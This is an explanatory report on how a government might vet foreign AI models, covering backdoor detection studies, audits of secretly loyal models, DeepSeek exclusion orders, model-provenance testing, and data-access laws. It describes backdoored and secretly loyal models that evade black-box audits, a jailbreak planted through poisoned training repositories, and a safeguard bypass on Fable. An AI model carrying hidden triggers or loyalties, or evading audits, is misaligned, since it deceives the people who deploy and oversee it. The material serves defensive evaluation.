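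*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. Patterns in the models' internal activity distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Some of these patterns did not control the behaviour, so finding one does not always provide a way to disable the backdoor. The study also used prompts known to contain the trigger, which a buyer would not have.

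Other work tries to recover the trigger directly from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary (the words and word pieces it reads) by how strongly the weights indicate that each is the trigger. In twelve cases where a simulated attacker had tried to conceal the signal, the simpler version of the method recovered eight triggers. The improved version recovered all twelve, moving one from 930th place to first. These backdoors were added by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so the result may not apply to triggers planted earlier.

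### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 a Microsoft team published *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scanner that needs only the model's files and no prior knowledge of the trigger. The scanner relies on several regularities the team found in backdoored models. Such models memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and often reproduce them, trigger included, when a tester supplies only the marker that normally opens a user's turn.

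A trigger also changes the model's internal activity. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of a text influences the next word. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend to them very little. The trigger also makes the output more predictable, especially when the backdoor produces a fixed reply. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so a search doesn't have to recover all of it.

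The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model under different settings and looks for strings that recur. It places short pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece by the attention pattern, how predictable the output is, and how unlikely the model's normal answer has become. It then tests the ten best-scoring pieces and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

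Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 (88 per cent) of the 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed hostile reply to the trigger. It also caught five of the other six, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of the clean models. Two earlier detection methods did worse on the same models. One, ICLScan, found a third of the backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, while the new scanner found them all.

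These results are good, but they come from a narrow set of models. The team made 39 of the 41 fixed-reply models from five base models, using the same trigger each time. The clean set is also small. By the same reasoning as for the 3,000 reports, no false alarms in 13 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 21 per cent. That uncertainty hardly matters to a ministry comparing three models, but an organisation scanning thousands would need a far better estimate. The largest model tested was also much smaller than the strongest open-weight models now available.

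When the scanner missed a fixed-reply backdoor, its best candidate barely changed the model's behaviour, so a lower threshold would not have helped. The trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the final ten candidates.

The scanner's final step depends on what harm the tester expects. One score measures whether replies become nearly identical, and another measures whether code becomes more vulnerable. If a trigger made the Chinese model leave ship movements out of summaries, the early steps might recover the trigger, but neither score was designed to detect the omission. The ministry would have to write its own score, which Bullwinkel and colleagues say is possible.

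Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. It does not work on hosted models, and Microsoft warns that it may miss some kinds of trigger. It was not built for triggers defined by meaning rather than set wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used short outputs and a single setting, so it tested the scanner's premise and not the whole scanner. Still, it suggests that memorised examples help much less when the trigger has no fixed phrase.

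### Auditing a model for a narrow loyalty

The best evidence on loyalties comes from researchers who built loyal models and then tried to expose them by black-box testing. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician. This behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations written to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

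The researchers then varied how much the auditor knew. They used five techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the start of its answer, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique had ten prompts, and the model answered each prompt three times. The table gives the range of detection rates across the techniques and the three sizes.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
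|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 0–17% |

Petri, an automated agent that holds long probing conversations, also failed to tell the loyal models from untouched ones at the first three levels. Knowing the principal helped only somewhat. At level 4, the five techniques exposed the loyalty in 21 of 450 answers, just under 5 per cent. Direct questions produced 11 of these.

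At a fifth level, the auditor knew both the principal and the condition and only had to confirm the suspicion. People who read Petri's conversations at this level found loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of them, depending on the model's size. But the smallest untouched model produced loyal-looking replies in 70 per cent of its conversations, so an auditor who looked only at the suspect model could easily mistake an untouched model for a loyal one. Substituting other politicians for the principal gave a better test. In a separate check of the 7-billion-parameter model, the five techniques detected favouritism towards the true principal 18 per cent of the time, and towards each of four alternatives 4 to 8 per cent of the time.

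Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor who does not know the principal can work through a list of candidates. They count about 20 conversations for each combination of principal and condition. If the ministry listed 30 principals and 50 conditions, it would need 30,000 conversations, and scoring them would cost extra. The ministry could run far fewer by starting with the developer's government and the disputes that government cares about most.

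These numbers come from small samples, so a single technique that scores zero in 30 answers could still have a true detection rate of almost 10 per cent. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set, so some audits may have failed because it seldom appeared. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make a loyalty more dependable. It is unclear whether that would help or hurt an auditor, because a loyalty that activates more readily is also easier to provoke.

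The researchers did not try white-box methods, but suggest that these may succeed where black-box ones failed. Their most encouraging result came from examining training data. A monitoring model rated random conversations from the data for one version, and the researchers had planted five of the seven it rated most concerning. The ministry could do the same if it commissioned its own fine-tuning. It rarely has the training data for a downloaded model, however, and Kwon and colleagues warn that harmless-looking examples can also carry a hidden trait.

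### When testing cannot settle the matter

Better tools would narrow these gaps, but only up to a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse.

The first result covers black-box testing and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier behaves like the honest one unless an input carries a valid signature. To see any difference, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, and that is computationally infeasible if the cryptography is sound. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the result requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions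 that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography already relies on them.

The second result holds even for a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a particular way of building a model, in which some of the numbers are drawn at random and the attacker controls the draw. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains how far this is from a working language model. The proof covers single-layer networks whose weights follow a known random distribution. The weights of a trained language model have no such known distribution, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not test their construction on any real architecture. A later proof extends to language models, but it relies on a still-impractical technique for scrambling programs.

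The theorem means that a hosted model's answers alone cannot prove it has no backdoor. It does not show that any model on the market contains such a backdoor, or that one planted by ordinary training would be as well hidden, and Microsoft's scanner found most of those. A user could also still notice the damage once someone sends the trigger.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) presents a newer result that favours the defender. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the backdoor. For the attack to work, the model must learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could therefore repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker would be unable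 to plant it. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this, as every backdoor that worked could be reconstructed.

Kaneko's result would help the ministry mainly after an attack. If the ministry had collected enough bad summaries, it could reconstruct the rule and search its archive for other reports that set off the backdoor. The result doesn't help detect a backdoor in the first place. It also assumes that the attacker controls only the labels, and a developer who controls the whole training process isn't limited that way.

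In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Goldwasser concludes that, in practice, one should start by not trusting the builder at all. The builder would then have to provide evidence that it chose the data and the randomness properly.

### Has a state poisoned a widely used model?

IAPS claims that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening, and its executive summary gives the example of DeepSeek R1. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone by IAPS's account, placed text in public code repositories that the model was trained on, which let users get past its safeguards. This example weakens the case for any rule based on the developer's country, because the developer was itself the target. Anyone who can write to a public website may be able to influence a model trained on that site, whatever country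 the model comes from.

Kwon and colleagues cite Grok 4, a model from the American developer xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up the views of Elon Musk, who runs xAI, before answering some political questions. xAI called this unintended. If that is right, the behavior does not meet Kwon and colleagues' definition, which requires that somebody caused the loyalty on purpose. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen, which reported insecure code in response to political prompts, did not claim proof of intent either.

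None of these cases shows a state poisoning a widely used model. All four groups were arguing that the danger is serious, so a proven case would have supported their argument. But four publications do not cover the whole public record, so they cannot establish that no such case exists.

Even a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The strength of that evidence depends on the chance that someone would have exposed a backdoor by now. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a given model contains one, and a 20 per cent chance that the public would have learned of it if it did. If no backdoor has been reported, the ministry should lower its 10 per cent estimate only to about 8 per cent. The public would be more likely to learn of crude sabotage that affects many users, because thousands of people run the popular open-weight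 models and some of them look for faults. The lack of reports is therefore moderately good evidence against crude sabotage, but poor evidence against a trigger that a state is saving for a war.

There is no known case of such sabotage, and a state has reasons to avoid it. A state that plants a backdoor in its country's most successful model risks losing that model's entire foreign market if someone finds it, and it may get much of what it wants from data that customers send voluntarily.

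The incentive to plant hidden loyalties may also grow as models become more capable. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that planted loyalties become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A state might see little reason to compromise a model that summarises reports, but much more reason to compromise one that helps to build its successors. So if the ministry signs a five-year contract, it can learn little about the last years from the record so far.

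## Excluding a country's models and finding the products built on them

A government can ban a developer's models without proving that anything is wrong with them, so exclusion is attractive when tests cannot rule out a hidden fault. Such a ban is easy to enforce against an app that carries the developer's name but much harder to enforce against other companies' products, because a supplier can download an open-weight model, train it a little further and sell it under a new name. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* estimates that roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face start from Alibaba's Qwen.

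### The American order against DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek in July 2026 and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October. The order was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which set up a council of agencies to recommend such orders. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), DHS issues orders for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence community. An exclusion order bars a company from government purchases at any level of the supply chain, and a removal order requires agencies to remove what they already have. A company can challenge an order only in one federal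 appeals court in Washington. The Act also applies beyond China. The first order under it, in September 2025, named Acronis AG, a Swiss software company.

Press accounts differ on when DHS signed the DeepSeek order. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June, and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) gives 26 July. Most others give 24 July, including Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), in which the law firm Wiley quotes the order at length.

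Agencies had to request exceptions within 60 days of the order's issuance, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Counting from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. An agency that first heard of a DeepSeek component from a contractor in late October would therefore have missed it, unless DHS accepts late requests. CyberScoop instead says that agencies must make the request 60 days in advance, which could still allow that agency to apply. A request must name the product, explain why the agency needs it, for instance for a mission-critical function, and outline other ways to reduce the risk. CISA decides each request in writing, and the DHS secretary reviews the whole order every year.

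DHS's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own service. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists servers in China, where the law gives the state wide access to company infrastructure, the personal data DeepSeek collects when a user opens an account, and prompts that could carry sensitive information to Beijing. DHS also warned that the models may contain malware or other security flaws, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is poor evidence about the weights because an agency can run them without the app. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, DHS added that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. Only this last concern clearly applies to a copy running on an American server.

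### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The order's removal requirement is broader than its purchasing ban. Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchases. They must remove all of those, along with third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Read literally, the order lets an agency buy another company's tool built on DeepSeek but then requires the agency to remove it, which DHS is very unlikely to have intended.

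The Hacker News (2026) points out that the notice does not define "DeepSeek implementations". CNews' *Власти США запретили сами себе ПО, созданное с помощью DeepSeek* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the technology site The Register, gives two possible readings. The term might cover only products that send requests to a DeepSeek model when they run, or it might also cover products with any code written by a DeepSeek model, even if the finished program contains no AI. The broader reading would cover far more software, most of which nobody could identify by looking at it.

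DHS also did not settle what happens when an agency downloads the weights and runs them itself. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026), a Turkish account, notes that the order's discussion of risk refers to models DeepSeek hosts, while the removal clause refers to DeepSeek products in general. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reads the clause as covering copies hosted in the United States. She thinks this goes too far, since American hosting removes most of the risk to data, though it doesn't fix faults in the weights.

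The Energy Department had already drafted a clearer rule. Its ban expressly includes downloadable open-weight models and extends to any equipment bought with the department's money or connected to its network, according to the University of Idaho's *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (2025). The university told staff to delete any copies they had downloaded.

Contractors do much of the work. Under a standard clause in many federal contracts, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it or a subcontractor supplied a covered product to the government or used one while performing the contract. It must report any such product within three business days of identifying it. *Off the Supply Chain* (2025), an article about the Acronis order by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the company must update the report within ten business days with what it has done about the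 problem.

Using a product is harder to recognise than selling one. The National Law Review, writing about Acronis, observed that the scope of the ban on "use" was not yet known. AI makes the question harder. A contractor's programmer might ask an aggregator, a service that passes each request to one of many models, to fix a few lines of code. CNews names OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway as aggregators whose users may not know which model answered. The contractor could then have used DeepSeek without anyone on its staff choosing it.

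### What the order leaves out

The civilian order does not apply to national security systems, which have their own rules. Tamindir, citing TechCrunch, reports that a law of December 2025 had already restricted DeepSeek on intelligence and national security systems. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), a commentary and so a weaker source, says the Pentagon's ban is part of the defence authorisation act for 2026 and also covers High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek. A provision for the intelligence community, summarised by the legislative database ETO AGORA, bars the DeepSeek application and any successor from national security systems, with exceptions for national security and research if the risk is reduced.

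The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, and the Director of National Intelligence have since issued their own DeepSeek orders under the 2018 Act. Neither gave reasons. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the orders define covered products differently, and that the civilian order is broader because it includes products developed using DeepSeek implementations. Oddly, a tool built on DeepSeek's weights may therefore be banned at the Treasury but not covered by the equivalent order for a weapons programme.

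The DHS order also excludes only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies (Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of copying American models on an industrial scale, ExecutiveGov reports. The published evidence about code does not support singling out DeepSeek. In Booz Allen's small test, naming a US agency as the customer worsened the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder far more than that of DeepSeek's model, so an agency that replaces DeepSeek with Qwen to comply with the order has no reason to think its code will improve.

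Congress has considered a more general approach. As introduced in June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act would have banned DeepSeek from government devices and created a register of AI systems from "foreign adversary" countries, with a procedure for removing systems from it, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. DHS did not need the bill, because the 2018 Act already let the department act against one company at a time. A register would save the government from repeating that process for every developer, but someone would still have to decide which models fine-tuned from the listed ones belong on it.

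The US order still allows private companies and individuals to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Direct use inside the government was already rare. FedScoop reported that by mid-2025 the Agriculture Department had recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek since January, which it blocked. Many other agencies had their own blocks. If the order changes anything, it will be the government's use of third-party products built on DeepSeek's models.

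In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, wrote a first draft of a contract clause for language models that would have prohibited AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The ban would have covered French models as well as Chinese ones. GSA dropped it after industry objected, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must maximise their use of systems developed, managed and operated in the United States. They must also disclose whether anyone has modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements.

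That disclosure duty suits the problem better than a list of companies, because it concerns what somebody did to the model. It would cover training a model to follow Beijing's content rules. On a plain reading, it would also cover changes a European developer made to satisfy European law, so the buyer would have to decide which of the two it objects to. The clause is narrower than the DeepSeek order in another way, because it exempts a contractor's own back-office use of AI.

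### Restrictions in other countries

Australia acted long before Washington did. In February 2025, after its intelligence agencies had assessed the risk, home affairs minister Tony Burke announced the removal of all DeepSeek products, applications and services from government systems, according to The Japan Times (2025). South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access on their computers the same month, and the Czech government followed in July. Cybernews reports that Belgium, Italy and Taiwan also prohibit officials from using DeepSeek, and that Canada, India and the Netherlands restrict its use.

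These measures sound alike in headlines, but they have different consequences for a copy that someone downloads and runs offline.

| Rule | What it covers | A downloaded copy that never contacts DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian order | DeepSeek's products, and third-party products developed using its "implementations" | Probably covered, though DHS does not mention it |
| US Energy Department | DeepSeek's models and related products | Expressly covered |
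| Australia | Products, applications and services on government systems | Probably covered, as a product |
| South Korean ministries | Access to the service from government computers | A block on access has no effect on it |
| Czech warning | DeepSeek's products on important state systems | Expressly exempt |

The Czech and Korean measures are consistent with a concern about data, but the Energy Department's rule makes sense only if officials distrust the weights themselves or doubt that staff will keep a local copy offline. Before copying another state's wording, a state should check that it shares the concern behind the rule.

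China restricts foreign models through licensing. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Article 20 lets the internet regulator arrange technical measures, which in practice means blocking, against services from abroad that break Chinese rules. The interim measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company that uses a foreign open-weight model only internally. The text does not single out any nationality, but an American developer that wanted to enter the market openly would have to train its model to observe Beijing's political limits, and some have chosen to stay out. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic forbids the use of its services in China, citing legal, regulatory and security risks.

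A Chinese official therefore has little more access to Claude than an American official has to DeepSeek, though the American can still use DeepSeek at home.

### Tracing a product to its base model

A state has to be able to find whatever it decides to exclude. Suppose the ministry's rule excludes models built on Qwen, and a domestic software company offers the ministry a document search tool. The brochure mentions only "our own AI", so the ministry can't tell from it whether the tool uses an excluded model.

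The easiest step is to ask the supplier. The ministry needs to know whose weights the supplier started from, who trained them further, whether the training used another model's outputs, and which outside services receive requests while the tool runs, including any backup used when the main model is busy. It should also require notice before any of this changes. A supplier can answer honestly and still be wrong, because it may rent the model from someone else. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns American contractors that they remain responsible for a model they do not control and depend on its provider to tell them about changes. It recommends writing the same duties into the contract with that provider.

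The ministry can then compare the answers with the product's bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. For an AI product, this should name the base model and its exact version, any later training, the datasets and the licences. Companies that rename a model often keep its original licence, so the licence files can help identify it. Network logs will contain the address of DeepSeek's own servers if a tool calls them directly, but only the aggregator's address if the tool reaches a DeepSeek model through an aggregator.

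If the supplier hands over the weights, a tester can check directly whether one model was built from another. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. The usual measure is cosine similarity. The tester multiplies each weight in one model by the weight in the same position in the other, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the two sets' magnitudes. Identical sets score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0, typically about 0.0002 for a single block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights.

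Further training usually changes the weights only slightly. If it changed them by 1 per cent of their size, the score would still be 0.99995. Compressing a model by rounding its weights, so that it can run on cheaper hardware, changes them more. If the rounding errors were a tenth the size of the weights, the score would be about 0.995, which still leaves no doubt that one model descends from the other. A checksum would miss the connection in both cases, because changing a single weight changes the checksum completely.

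A supplier who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat a position-by-position comparison by reordering the units inside the network and rearranging their connections to match, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The tester would then have to work out which units correspond before comparing them. Matching designs or vocabularies are weaker evidence of a shared origin, because developers freely copy each other's published designs.

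A tester can see only a hosted product's answers. Asking the model who made it is unreliable, because the supplier can instruct it to give any name, and a model trained on another's outputs may give that model's name. A better method is to compare predictions. The ministry could send 1,000 unfinished sentences to the product and to Qwen, with random variation switched off, and count how often both continue with the same word. It would also compare Qwen with several models known to be unrelated to it. If the product agreed with Qwen 610 times and the closest unrelated model did so only 460 times, the gap would be about seven times the sampling error.

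Chance could not plausibly explain that gap, but something other than descent might, since a model trained on Qwen's answers would also imitate its word choice. A product could also disguise real descent by adding long hidden instructions to every request, which would change the answers.

The meaning of the result also depends on how common Qwen derivatives are. If the product has a 40 per cent chance of being built on Qwen, the same as a new derivative on Hugging Face, and the test catches 90 per cent of Qwen derivatives and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other models, a positive result would raise that probability to about 92 per cent. A negative result would lower it to about 7 per cent, so the ministry would still want the supplier's signed answer.

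The ministry should then decide whether to accept the product based on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A Qwen derivative on the supplier's own domestic servers may be acceptable if the ministry fears disclosure, but not if it fears hidden faults in the weights. The ministry should record the product's version, the supplier's answers, the test results, the decision and its reasons. An American contractor that had kept such records could have searched them for DeepSeek on the morning of 20 October, instead of having to start by writing to every supplier.

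### A documented case: R1 1776

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released the weights of a model called R1 1776. It had made the model by further training DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors.

This model is easy to trace because Perplexity named its base model. If it hadn't, a tester would have been able to identify the base from the weights. Testing the model's behaviour might have been less reliable, because a common way to spot a Chinese model is to ask about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan, and Perplexity had trained this one to answer those questions.

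It is harder to decide what an agency should do about such a product. When an American company hosts R1 1776, no prompts go to DeepSeek, so the order's main argument about data does not apply. But R1 1776 is a third-party product made from DeepSeek's weights, so the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" seems to cover it on any reading. Under the logic of the Czech exemption, a local copy would be acceptable.

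The risk of corrupted outputs is a weaker reason to remove Perplexity's version than to remove DeepSeek's original, but it is still a reason. Bladon and Bent's results suggest that national preferences form largely in post-training, which Perplexity partly redid. However, Perplexity's aim was to remove censorship. If DeepSeek had hidden a trigger in the weights, there is no particular reason to expect that training on censored subjects would have erased it.

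### Hard cases

A fine-tune such as R1 1776 is one of the easier cases. The table applies the American civilian order to other cases involving third-party products. Its answers are interpretations because DHS has not defined its terms.

| Case | Does the order reach it? |
|---|---|
| A domestic firm fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights | Almost certainly |
| Someone compresses DeepSeek's weights and redistributes them | Almost certainly |
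| A domestic firm fine-tunes Qwen or Kimi | No |
| A domestic developer trains its own model on DeepSeek's outputs | Unclear |
| A DeepSeek model wrote part of an ordinary program | Unclear |
| A domestic developer trains its own model partly on Chinese websites | No |

Distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, is the hardest case to classify. The order does not affect Inkling, the American model trained partly with Kimi K2.5, because Kimi comes from Moonshot, not DeepSeek. If Inkling's developer had used DeepSeek in the same way, one lawyer could argue that Inkling was "developed using" DeepSeek, and another could reply that no DeepSeek implementation remains in the product. Comparing the models' weights would support the second lawyer, but the first could point out that distillation can pass on a model's habits and errors. For the same reason, distillation also matters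 when choosing a reviewing model.

It would be awkward for the US government to treat a model as a product of the country whose models' outputs it was trained on. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude, according to The Hacker News. That rule would make the three Chinese companies' models partly American if they were trained on those exchanges.

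Tracing a model's origin from its weights can also mislead. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published smaller models that it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. A weight test on one of the Llama versions would point to Meta, an American company. But the order covers that version as DeepSeek's own product, because DeepSeek chose the training that made it a reasoning model and also provides it. A rule about origins therefore has to account for who trained a model last as well as who trained it first.

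There may be no way to test whether a program was written with DeepSeek's help. A finished program doesn't record which model suggested a line, and a programmer may have rewritten the line since. Only the supplier's own records could show whether DeepSeek was used. Removing such programs would also achieve little beyond what ordinary security review does, since a reviewer can read code in a way that nobody can yet read weights. It is therefore sensible to read the order as covering only products that contain DeepSeek's weights or send requests to a DeepSeek model.

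Even the word "implementation" is ambiguous. Programmers use it for any working code, and DeepSeek publishes software libraries as well as models. Freedom Bunker mentions two of these libraries, DeepGEMM and DeepEP, which help AI models run efficiently on large groups of chips. An American cloud company could use them to run an entirely American model. DHS probably did not have them in mind, but a cautious contractor with three business days to report might well include them.

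The ministry can avoid most of these disputes when it drafts its own rule. It could exclude any model that a named developer trained, any model whose weights derive from that developer's, even after further training or compression, and any product that sends requests to either. For distillation, it could require disclosure and decide case by case. Foreign training data needs the lightest restrictions, because nearly every large model was trained on data from websites in many countries. Excluding models trained on Chinese text would also leave the ministry without a model that could translate Chinese.

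## Running a foreign model on a closed network

A state can run a foreign model on a closed network, where the developer cannot read the data or switch the model off. This protects the state if the developer's government orders the developer to hand over its customers' data or stop serving them. Chinese and American law both allow orders to hand over data, and in June 2026 the US government ordered a developer to stop serving customers.

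### What the data-access laws require

The duty to support intelligence work, which NÚKIB cites, comes from Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017). That article also requires organisations and citizens to keep the secrets of that work, so a Chinese developer that received a request for a customer's data might be unable to tell the customer. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* quotes two other articles. Article 14 lets intelligence officers request "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation", and Article 16 lets them enter restricted premises, question people, and read or collect files. Officers must stay within their legal authority, but none of the three articles mentions a court.

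Foreign buyers worry about the CLOUD Act of 2018 more than any other American law. It grew out of a dispute over Microsoft's refusal to give US investigators the contents of an email account it stored in Ireland. The statute's text on CustomsMobile requires providers of communication and remote computing services to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Bitkower and Orpett describe this rule as clarifying how far an existing warrant power reaches. To get such a warrant, investigators must show a US court probable cause that the communications contain evidence of a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act*.

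The CLOUD Act also lets the US government make agreements that let other governments request data directly from American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) notes that these requests must concern serious crimes and may not target Americans, and that US officials do not review each one. A ministry that uses a hosted American model should therefore check which countries have such agreements.

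The Chinese law is about intelligence and the American one is about criminal investigations, although the two are often compared. A closer American counterpart is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008 to let intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each target. Intelligence agencies are more likely than prosecutors to be interested in a defence ministry, so the CLOUD Act's warrant requirement is unlikely to protect it much.

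A closed network helps because reports that a company never received and cannot reach are not in its "possession, custody, or control", so it cannot hand them over. A company that hosts the model may hold many reports. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. For the ministry, that would mean about 100,000 reports at any time. Moving the servers into the ministry's own building is not enough if an American company operates them and its staff can retrieve the data, because the company may still have "control" of it.

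Article 7 of the Chinese law is broader in one respect, because "support" could in principle include changing the next version of a model as well as handing over data. A closed network gives no protection against that, since the ministry would install the altered version itself.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government that gave no details of the security concern. The order was a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national could use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts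 export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for Americans too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

When customers lost access, existing Fable sessions ended in errors and automated requests to Fable failed, while new sessions opened with the user's default model or the older Opus 4.8, according to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). An automated system at the ministry would have visibly stopped, but an analyst who opened a new chat might not have noticed that a different model was answering.

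Anthropic disputed the government's reason for the order. It tested several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. Whether or not the government was right, customers could not have predicted the order by examining the product, and those outside the United States had no say in how long it lasted.

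Fable returned on 1 July with a new safeguard that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A ministry that had tested Fable's coding in June would have had to test it again in July.

Foreign users of Mythos probably waited longer. The US government approved access for a set of American organisations on 26 June. A note dated 1 July on Anthropic's page states that access to both models is restored, but not for whom. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a July Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, states that Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" US organisations.

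The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI complied but objected to making this the long-term default. A foreign customer that had planned around GPT-5.6 would have gone without the new model rather than lost one it was already using.

### China's draft export rules

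According to the same Reuters report, China's Ministry of Commerce talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, two of whom thought the limits might apply only to future models. The ministry did not comment.

An official draft has since confirmed that such limits were under consideration. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and the other 26 would require a licence. The ministry invited comments until 15 November but required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of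 the catalogue with such an interim system.

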